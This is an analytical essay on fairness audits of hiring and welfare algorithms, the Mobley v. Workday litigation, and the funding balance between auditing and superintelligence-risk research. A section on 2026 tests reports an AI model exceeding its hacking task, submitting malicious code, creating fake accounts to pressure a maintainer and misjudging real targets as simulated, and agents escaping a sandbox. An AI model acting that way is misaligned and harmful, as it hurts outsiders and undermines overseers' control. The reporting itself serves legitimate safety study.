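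After the first audit, Microsoft described in a blog post how it had changed its training data and testing so that its product would perform similarly across skin tones and sexes. The audit therefore probably influenced at least this company, though the size of its effect is unknown. A stronger study would audit many products, publish the results for a random half, and retest them all a year later.

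### Which audits lead to action

Birhane and colleagues studied the effects of audits across the field, using 341 academic audits published between 2018 and 2022 and examples of work by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultancies. They judged that journalists' audits had the most impact. One investigation contributed to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. Campaign groups also had significant effects, often through the courts. The effects of audits by academics were usually unclear, as were those of audits by consultancies, which disclose little of their work.

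One likely reason is that academic auditors seldom demand anything. Among abstracts of academic audits that examined a product, model or algorithm, 32.5% mentioned bias in some form but only 14% mentioned accountability. Birhane and colleagues found that an audit has more impact when the auditors name their target and state what it should do. Critics thought the audit that HireVue commissioned was too general to support a specific demand. The company stopped analysing candidates' faces only after a campaign group filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

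The ranking is weak evidence. For journalism, the survey examined two prominent newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup, and newsrooms become prominent partly through successful investigations. It also counted media coverage as a form of impact, which favours newsrooms. Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's goal, target, scope and communication matter more than who conducts it and when.

More recent cases are mixed. Epic improved its sepsis model, but it had begun the revision before the Michigan study criticizing the model appeared. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions kept using its model for benefit advances after publishing findings of large disparities.

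### The lawsuit against Workday

Courts can order remedies that auditors can only recommend, and an audit can supply the evidence of disparity that a disparate-impact case needs. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a closely watched US case on hiring software, the applicants are still trying to obtain such evidence.

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's recruitment software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected every time, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Some rejections allegedly arrived within hours. The plaintiffs argue that his CV could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution.

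Mobley and the plaintiffs who later joined him allege that Workday's software disadvantages Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people. Workday denies this, saying that its tools assess qualifications, not protected traits, and that its customers make the decisions.

A long run of rejections is weak evidence by itself. The plaintiffs cite testimony from a Workday witness that employers received more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. At those odds, fewer than one person in 2,000 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But the odds vary greatly between jobs. If each application had a 2% chance of an offer, about 13% of people would be rejected all 100 times.

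The main rulings so far concern which claims can proceed and what evidence the plaintiffs can get:

- **2024:** Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those of disparate impact, as Labor and Employment Law Insights explains. She held that Workday was not an employment agency but could be its customers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).
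- **May 2025:** Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide group claim, known as a collective.
- **March 2026:** She ruled that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, according to HR Dive (2026). In July she refused Workday permission for an immediate appeal, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records.
- **May 2026:** A magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests or its customers' applicant data.
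- **June 2026:** Lin allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its headquarters there. She also kept a claim that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not had permission to add it.

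The "California lawsuit" in the June headlines is this same case. The ruling on California law also matters to other vendors. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Lin held that Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law, so none of these rulings finds that the software discriminated against anyone.

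### The evidence the applicants cannot get

The May 2026 ruling shows how hard it can be to obtain an audit for use in court. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. But Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected the tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the purpose was legal advice. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she also ruled that Workday had not given up the privilege by mentioning the tests in public. Their law firm advises employers to arrange bias testing in the same way.

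The plaintiffs could run their own analysis if they had the applicants' records. But CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that the court found Workday did not control those records, because its contracts give customers ownership of the data. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to find a solution, and she ordered Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

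In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes of applicants for their claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of these people. It also says that two different companies built the three features in dispute, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings.

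This objection is serious, and an auditor would also have to test each feature at each employer's settings. Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. But people join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them, so their accounts will describe rejection whether or not a feature was on. A useful comparison would include everyone who applied and test whether the gap between older and younger applicants widens when an employer switches a feature on.

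The plaintiffs' expert has not made that comparison. Workday says the expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained so far do not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. If the plaintiffs win certification, they will still have to prove discrimination.

Private cases like Mobley's matter more now because the EEOC, which had supported his, ordered its staff in September 2025 to close all disparate-impact investigations. After the EEOC dropped a delivery driver's complaint, she sued the agency and lost, though the judge noted that she could still sue the employer herself.

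In January 2026, some job applicants brought a different kind of claim against another vendor, Eightfold AI, under a law on consumer reports (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). They allege that it compiled "hidden" reports on candidates without letting them correct mistakes. If the claim succeeds, applicants could gain access to their records without first showing a disparity.

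### The charge that audits protect bad systems

Some critics think audits can do more than fail to help. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that they make harmful systems look respectable, and Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that they start too late, once an organisation has already decided what its system is for. Together, the two essays support an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

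1. Audits measure what is easy to measure and convenient for the client.
2. They take the system's purpose for granted.
3. A completed audit makes the system look legitimate.
4. An audit can therefore shield a harmful system from a challenge that might have ended it.

The first premise fits many audits by hired auditors, including those that do only the minimum New York's law requires. But the problem it describes comes from how organisations commission audits, and auditors can largely avoid it by setting the measures in advance and publishing the counts for each group.

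Ragnedda and Ruiu cite the hospital algorithm as evidence for the second premise. But researchers found that algorithm's fault through an audit that questioned its target, so the premise does not hold for all audits, though it does hold for those that only compare error rates. Ragnedda and Ruiu call the risk "bias laundering", in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, and an audit then gives it authority with the public.

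Their remedy is a "power test" of four questions, which the invented agency could answer as part of its audit:

- **Who defined the problem?** The agency would have to explain why it chose a risk score over a clearer form.
- **Who controls the system?** Its contract should guarantee access to change logs and independent tests, and let it leave the vendor without losing its data.
- **Who benefits, and who bears the errors?** The agency may save staff time while honest families spend theirs collecting documents.
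- **Who can contest a decision?** A family should be able to reach an official who can correct the file and restart the payment promptly.

These questions would expose problems that equal error rates can hide. But Ragnedda and Ruiu want to add them to existing assessments without creating a new regulator, so organisations would often assess themselves. Consulting the people affected is not enough if they cannot stop the project. Amsterdam's Participation Council called for an end to the welfare experiment, but the city went ahead with a live pilot.

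Some evidence supports the third premise, including cases of vendors advertising narrow audits as proof of fairness. No one knows how often an audit deters a regulator or a campaign. The theatre essay relies on examples, and some are wrong. It says developers responded to the hospital audit by removing race from the algorithm's inputs, but race was never an input.

Concluding that an audit reduces scrutiny also requires a comparison with what would have happened without one. A system that has not been audited does not necessarily attract more scrutiny. For example, the Dutch childcare model had been in use for about four years before the regulator received its first tip about nationality.

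### Systems that ended

Some investigations have discredited the systems they examined. Birhane and colleagues credit Foxglove, a non-profit legal group, with helping to end two British systems. One was the algorithm that the regulator Ofqual used to set A-level grades in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The other was a Home Office tool that sorted visa applications. In Idaho, the ACLU obtained an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to assistance for people with developmental disabilities.

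Audits were only part of the reason for these outcomes. Students protested across the country against the A-level grades, and lawyers threatened or brought legal action in all three cases. Still, the cases show that examining a system does not always help keep it in use. The pressure can also come from inside an organization. Amsterdam stopped Smart Check after its own pilot, and Amazon abandoned its hiring model after an internal review.

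The criticism remains strong where a client chooses the scope, nobody has to respond and the report can stay secret, as the Latin American child-welfare audit did. The theatre essay proposes that an organisation should not deploy a system whose false positive rate is more than 20% higher for one group than for another without a written justification. This rule would help with the lack of consequences. Amsterdam's first model, with a gap of 70% between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants, would have needed a justification. The rule would need a significance test for small groups. A justification is also easy to write, so the organisation should have to publish it, and people affected by the system should be able to challenge it before a regulator or court.

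## Why auditing draws less attention than superintelligence, and whether it should

People who audit decision systems compete for money and skilled staff with people who work on the risks of superintelligence, which is AI that would greatly exceed human ability across almost all cognitive tasks. Many researchers and donors fear that people could lose control of such a system, and that it could then kill or subjugate everyone. Nobody has built one, but hiring software and welfare models already affect millions of people, and some of those who study them think too much of the money goes to superintelligence risk.

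### The gap in funding

The largest private funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI is Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2025 it made 226 public grants, worth about $400 million, through the two funds that cover advanced AI and other global catastrophic risks. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. That leaves at most about $1 billion for AI safety, and probably less, because Coefficient also funds other causes.

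The whole field of AI safety and security is still small by the standards of philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts donations for limiting climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what donors gave for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450–750 million for AI safety and security.

Funders of work on present harms have much less money. The European AI & Society Fund raised €10 million in 18 months and has awarded €13.6 million across 27 countries since 2020, according to its announcement *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Coefficient gave more than twice what the fund has awarded since 2020 in a single $36.6 million grant to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may resist it. US foundations give more than the European fund. In November 2023, ten of them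 announced more than $200 million for work on current harms from AI, without a timetable. Spread over five years, that would be about $40 million a year.

None of these sums is a budget for auditing, and the two sides' categories do not match. The European fund also supports campaigns about privacy, children's use of chatbots and the electricity that data centres consume. Coefficient's AI grants pay for scholarships, data on the AI industry and tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, much of which has little to do with superintelligence. Both counts leave out government and commercial spending on things such as the salaries of regulators who investigate discrimination, the fees employers pay to auditors and AI companies' own safety research.

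Within philanthropy, though, the gap is too large for the labels to explain. Even if only a tenth of Coefficient's $400 million went to work on superintelligence, that would be $40 million in one year, more than double what the European fund has awarded for all its causes since 2020.

### Slow work with local results

An audit usually concerns one system in one place, and much of the work is getting evidence. The reporters who examined Amsterdam's welfare model first wrote to the city in January 2023 and published their findings in 2025. Outsiders may need a freedom of information request, and hired auditors may have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Even collecting the audits that employers had already published in New York took researchers hundreds of hours.

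An audit may produce a ratio of 0.76 for women shortlisted for full-time jobs through one agency in Barcelona. That number matters to women looking for full-time work there, but it provides little evidence about any other city and can soon go out of date.

People can understand a warning about superintelligence without local detail. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If they are right, the risk concerns everyone. Superintelligence also makes a good story. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the best-known books on superintelligence paint vivid pictures, which make it easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk. This is one person's opinion, but it fits the contrast between a story about the end of humanity and an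 audit that reports a ratio for one type of job.

A graduate who worries about superintelligence can see a paid route into working on it. Coefficient has paid for scholarships and for courses that trained more than 4,500 people, and it supports a research programme that reports 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. By contrast, Costanza-Chock and colleagues could identify only 438 individuals who audit algorithms. Money alone could explain much of the difference in who enters each field. Superintelligence may also carry more prestige, but this is conjecture.

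The public does not share the funders' priorities. Hoes and Gilardi found in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) that people think AI is both more capable of causing bias, misinformation and job losses than a catastrophe and more likely to do so. The greater attention to superintelligence therefore comes mainly from donors and some governments.

AlgorithmWatch, a European research and campaign group, has a political explanation for those donors' interest. Its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that fear of a distant catastrophe suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their current business. A company can fund safety research and look responsible without answering for the harm its products do now. This may describe some companies' motives, but it doesn't fit everyone who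 fears superintelligence. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most advanced models. Such a pause would cost AI companies far more than a bias audit.

Farrell and Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, trace the fear of superintelligence to fiction and call it a scandal that a 1990s science-fiction dream still shapes debate. But the origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true, and the people who make and fund advanced AI can overestimate or underestimate the danger.

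### The argument for putting auditing first

Joy Buolamwini, co-author of *Gender Shades* and founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said in October 2023 that when people call hypothetical existential harms more important than existing ones, money and lawmakers' attention move away from the existing harms.

AlgorithmWatch's version, two years later, is mainly about how people set priorities. Loi and colleagues accept that long-term risks deserve attention, but object to multiplying the chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live. The product is so large that even a 1% chance outweighs any harm to people alive today, and a violation of somebody's rights hardly counts. The probabilities are also opinions gathered by polling experts, and nobody can check them against past cases as they could with coin tosses. As evidence that resources follow this way of thinking, Loi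 and colleagues cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety as of 2023. Coefficient's public grants for 2025 alone exceed that figure.

Loi and colleagues also describe a route to catastrophe that they think forecasters neglect, though they concede that their claim of bias needs empirical research. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, a weakened democracy could fail to cooperate with others, and the world could then be unable to deal with a threat to its survival. If so, work on present harms also reduces long-term risk. The chain is plausible, but each extra link makes the conclusion less certain.

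The case for putting auditing first rests on four claims: that present harms are documented, that auditing reduces them at modest cost, that the risk from superintelligence is speculative, and that attention to that risk draws attention away from present harms.

Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal show that decision systems in use have done real harm, but documenting that harm does not show that it is larger than every harm not yet seen.

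The second claim is weaker, because the evidence that audits change what organisations do is mixed, and a cheap audit that nobody acts on is poor value. Funders of work on superintelligence also have difficulty showing that the work they fund makes a difference. The successes Coefficient lists are tests that government institutes have adopted, research methods that others have taken up and people who have found jobs in the field. These are useful, but none is a measured reduction in the chance of a catastrophe.

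### The size of the possible loss

The case for giving priority to superintelligence does not depend on counting trillions of future people. If AI has a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone this century, the expected toll among the 8 billion people alive now is 8 million deaths. Many experts would put the chance higher. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as extinction. AlgorithmWatch is right that such answers are opinions, but the lack of a track record doesn't make the risk zero, and governments prepare for some wars and epidemics that have no close precedent.

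The loss would also be permanent. Most audits in this field find a problem after it has begun to hurt people, and the organisation can then stop, apologise and pay compensation. Some of the harm cannot be undone, as when Dutch parents lost custody of their children, but a society can still learn from the failure. Nobody could learn from an extinction, so people who take the risk seriously want to act before the evidence is complete. Coefficient argues that there is little time to do so, because many experts expect AI to surpass human abilities within a decade.

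*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. The possibility of an infinite harm, however improbable, can be used to justify almost anything. The essay also points out that although a large asteroid could end civilisation, society spends little on deflecting asteroids because it considers a strike unlikely.

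Both comparisons are weaker than they look. The calculation above uses a finite number of deaths, so a person who thinks the risk is one in 1,000 isn't relying on infinity. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, so there is no basis for assuming it is as unlikely as an asteroid strike.

Richards and colleagues make a better argument, based on what they call checkpoints. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and it could do without people only if mining, shipping and manufacturing ran without human workers. Richards and colleagues expect that change to take a long time and to give many warnings. This is a stronger reason to watch for the warnings than to delay all research until they appear, as the essay accepts.

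A larger weakness in the case for prioritizing superintelligence is that donors need to know how much their money would reduce a risk, not only how large the risk is. If $1 billion of research lowered the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. If it lowered the chance by one in 100 million, it would save 80, at $12.5 million each. Nobody knows which figure is closer, or whether some of the research increases the risk by helping companies build more capable systems.

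The strongest argument for auditing is that its supporters can point to specific failures that a specific check would have caught. Suppose an Australian auditor had spent $500,000 on recalculating a sample of debts before Robodebt began, with only a one in 100 chance that the government would listen. The scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts, so the audit would have prevented an expected $17.3 million of them, about 35 times its cost. The one in 100 is invented, but an auditor can make a better estimate by counting how often agencies act on audit findings. Auditing is also useful whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

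Robodebt is also a favourable example for auditing, because it was unusually large and its fault was unusually simple. A donor who pays for 100 audits will mostly get smaller findings, and some of those findings will have no effect.

### What advanced models did in tests in 2026

The claim that the risk is speculative was easier to defend in 2023. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

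AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted.

AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

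Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the company's models got into real systems without permission during tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. TNW reported that in July, agents built by OpenAI broke out of a restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* disclosed six examples of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

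These incidents answer one sceptical argument, that the danger is only speculative, because an advanced model has now tried to deceive people and attack strangers to finish a task. The reasons a model writes down can also be a poor guide to what it will do, which makes it harder to supervise.

These incidents are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and nothing in these accounts shows a lasting aim of their own or an attempt to take power. People also noticed and stepped in. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security staff spotted unusual data transfers on 28 July. The incidents don't establish whether more capable models will behave better or worse, or whether people could stop one far more intelligent than themselves.

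Nine in 43 is also not the rate at which such models misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the internet and switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general releases. According to Cyber Daily, the institute also acknowledged that it had set up the tasks wrongly, so that they had no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, thinking the instruction unnecessary.

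Anthropic's own search has the opposite problem. It covered about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents Anthropic had already identified, but a model can break into a real system only if it can reach one. The first stage of the scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Neither figure can be turned into a probability of catastrophe, and AlgorithmWatch's complaint about false precision would apply to any attempt.

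### Does concern about one reduce concern about the other?

The remaining claim is that superintelligence draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of it in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 in the US in February, 1,500 each in the US and the UK in May, and 4,800 in the US in June.

Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts given to different groups would differ only in subject. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

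As intended, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's capability to cause them (1–5)** | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
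| **Likelihood (1–10)** | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| **Impact (1–10)** | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and it goes against the distraction claim, because people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm. The one result in the claim's favor is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance (corrected p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce it. Based on the published figures, the third study's margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points in either likelihood or impact unlikely.

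This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about discrimination. However, it covers a single sitting rather than years of news coverage. More importantly, participants could rate every risk highly, because a high rating for one did not require a lower rating for another. A foundation that spends $10 million on one risk can't spend it on another, and a legislature can pass only so many laws in a session. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the finding for individuals but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

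In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says the debate should not be "either-or". His experiments support worrying about both current and future risks, but they can't show that budgets should cover both.

### How funders and legislators divided their attention

Evidence about institutions is thinner, and most of it is from 2023, when warnings about extinction became prominent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, citing a 2023 analysis by Grunewald. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the warnings that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini herself called it quite comprehensive.

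Grants did not fall either. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, so the annual amount roughly quadrupled. The foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also studies present harms, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023.

At the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

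This is weak evidence about a long-term effect. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so awards in August 2023 may reflect decisions from before the warnings. Funding might also have grown faster without the warnings. The figures rule out a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms in 2023, but not a gradual loss since then.

The clearest recent losses for auditing in the United States are the EEOC's retreat from disparate-impact cases and the narrowing of Colorado's AI law, and neither depended on fear of superintelligence.

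AlgorithmWatch's best evidence is about access to politicians. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a specialist with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about catastrophic risk had access to an influential legislator. To show that this distracted the Senate from discrimination, someone would also have to find a measure against discrimination that the Senate dropped or delayed as a result.

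The distraction claim may also be wrong to assume that money not spent on AI safety would go to auditing. If Coefficient stopped funding AI safety, the money would most likely go to its other causes, such as global health. But a foundation that funds both AI safety and auditing from one budget does face a trade-off, as does a researcher choosing a career.

Some laws could also help one cause at the other's expense. Richards and colleagues give the example of restrictions on publishing AI models. These might keep a dangerous model out of the wrong hands, but they would also make it harder for outsiders to examine models and could protect large companies from competition. Distraction is therefore possible, and finding it requires looking at particular budgets and bills.

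### What both kinds of work need

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against sharply separating catastrophic harms from other harms when defining the field. People who work on the two kinds of harm already face many of the same obstacles.

Auditing and research on superintelligence both need access that the developer or deployer would prefer not to give. An auditor of a hiring tool needs records of its decisions, and the researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents spent six days on the company's premises. A law that gave qualified outsiders a right to examine systems, with protection for trade secrets and personal data, could help both fields. A duty to keep logs, identify the version of a model and report serious failures could also help both.

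In both fields, it is also hard to make a test resemble real use. Language models could usually identify a simple hiring test as a test of fairness, and Mythos 5 reasoned, wrongly, that real people were part of a simulation. In each case, the tester has to work out whether the model would have acted differently if it had taken the situation to be real. The fields also share techniques. Safety researchers look for hidden behaviour in a model's internal activity, much as Karvonen and Marks looked for racial bias there.

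Both kinds of scrutiny also raise the question of who pays the auditor. Anthropic's reports on its own models are first-party audits, however frank they may be. Redwood Research, which helped to investigate OpenAI, is funded by donations, and TNW points out that more and more of this money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. An investigator whose income depends on the value of the companies it investigates has much the same conflict of interest as a bias auditor hired by an employer. If share prices fell, the budget for scrutiny would fall too, perhaps just when a company was cutting corners to survive.

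Loi and colleagues doubt that the two groups can cooperate for long. They think anyone who counts infinite future generations must always rank extinction above a present injustice, so dialogue with such people is impossible. That may be true of someone who applies the calculation without limit. But a person can fear superintelligence for the sake of people alive today, and the two groups can support the same law on access without agreeing which harm is worse.

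These needs overlap only partly. A researcher studying whether a model hides its intentions has no use for applicants' race or payslips, and research on controlling advanced AI doesn't help someone audit a points system like the Dutch student-grant model. A grant for "AI evaluation" could go entirely to one kind of work without helping the other. Shared needs are a good reason to write laws together, but each kind of work still needs its own funding.

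### A position between the two

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) rejects the choice between expecting superintelligence to sweep everything aside and defending institutions as they are. It announces a new research organisation, STABL, to work on positions between the two. Bommasani also led the study of pymetrics's hiring models. Narayanan used to make the distraction argument and has since said publicly that he was wrong.

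They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed of change will depend more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. A model might design a drug in a day, but clinical trials would still take years. They therefore want a broad set of defences besides making models behave as intended, and they think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand failures.

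Auditing fits this view well because an audit of a whole process examines both the organisation and the model. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, had already used Epic's sepsis model as an example of an error that was discovered in use. A hospital that can find and correct such an error is better prepared for a more capable system than a hospital that trusts the vendor's figures.

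Someone who fears superintelligence can reply that slow institutions protect us only while AI cannot get around them. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to pressure was such a bottleneck, a person who has to approve a change before it takes effect. The attempt failed, but a more persuasive system might succeed. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of rapid self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced, and they see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If later tests showed that gap closing, their position would be harder to defend.

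### Whether auditing should get more

The argument for putting auditing first does not show that donors should spend less on superintelligence. The possible loss is too large, and the behaviour of models in 2026 too worrying, to treat $450–750 million a year as obviously excessive. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion would disagree, and no audit or experiment can yet prove that person wrong. Most of the disagreement is about that probability and whether research can change it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial urging people to stop talking about AI doomsday, asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. Donors can care about both, but they still have to decide where the next dollar does more good.

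The funding gap between the two fields matters for that decision, because extra money usually achieves less in a field that already has a lot of it and has funded its best projects first. Five percent of Coefficient's 2025 grants on advanced AI and related risks would be $20 million, more than the European AI & Society Fund has ever awarded in total. Taking that much from superintelligence research would probably change its prospects very little, while auditors could buy things they often lack, such as random samples of unflagged cases, secure access to group data and a second audit after a repair. This argument depends on auditors being able to send their findings to someone who will act on them. In a city like New York, where the agency in charge barely looked for violations for two years, a donor might do better to pay for lawyers who can sue than for another audit.
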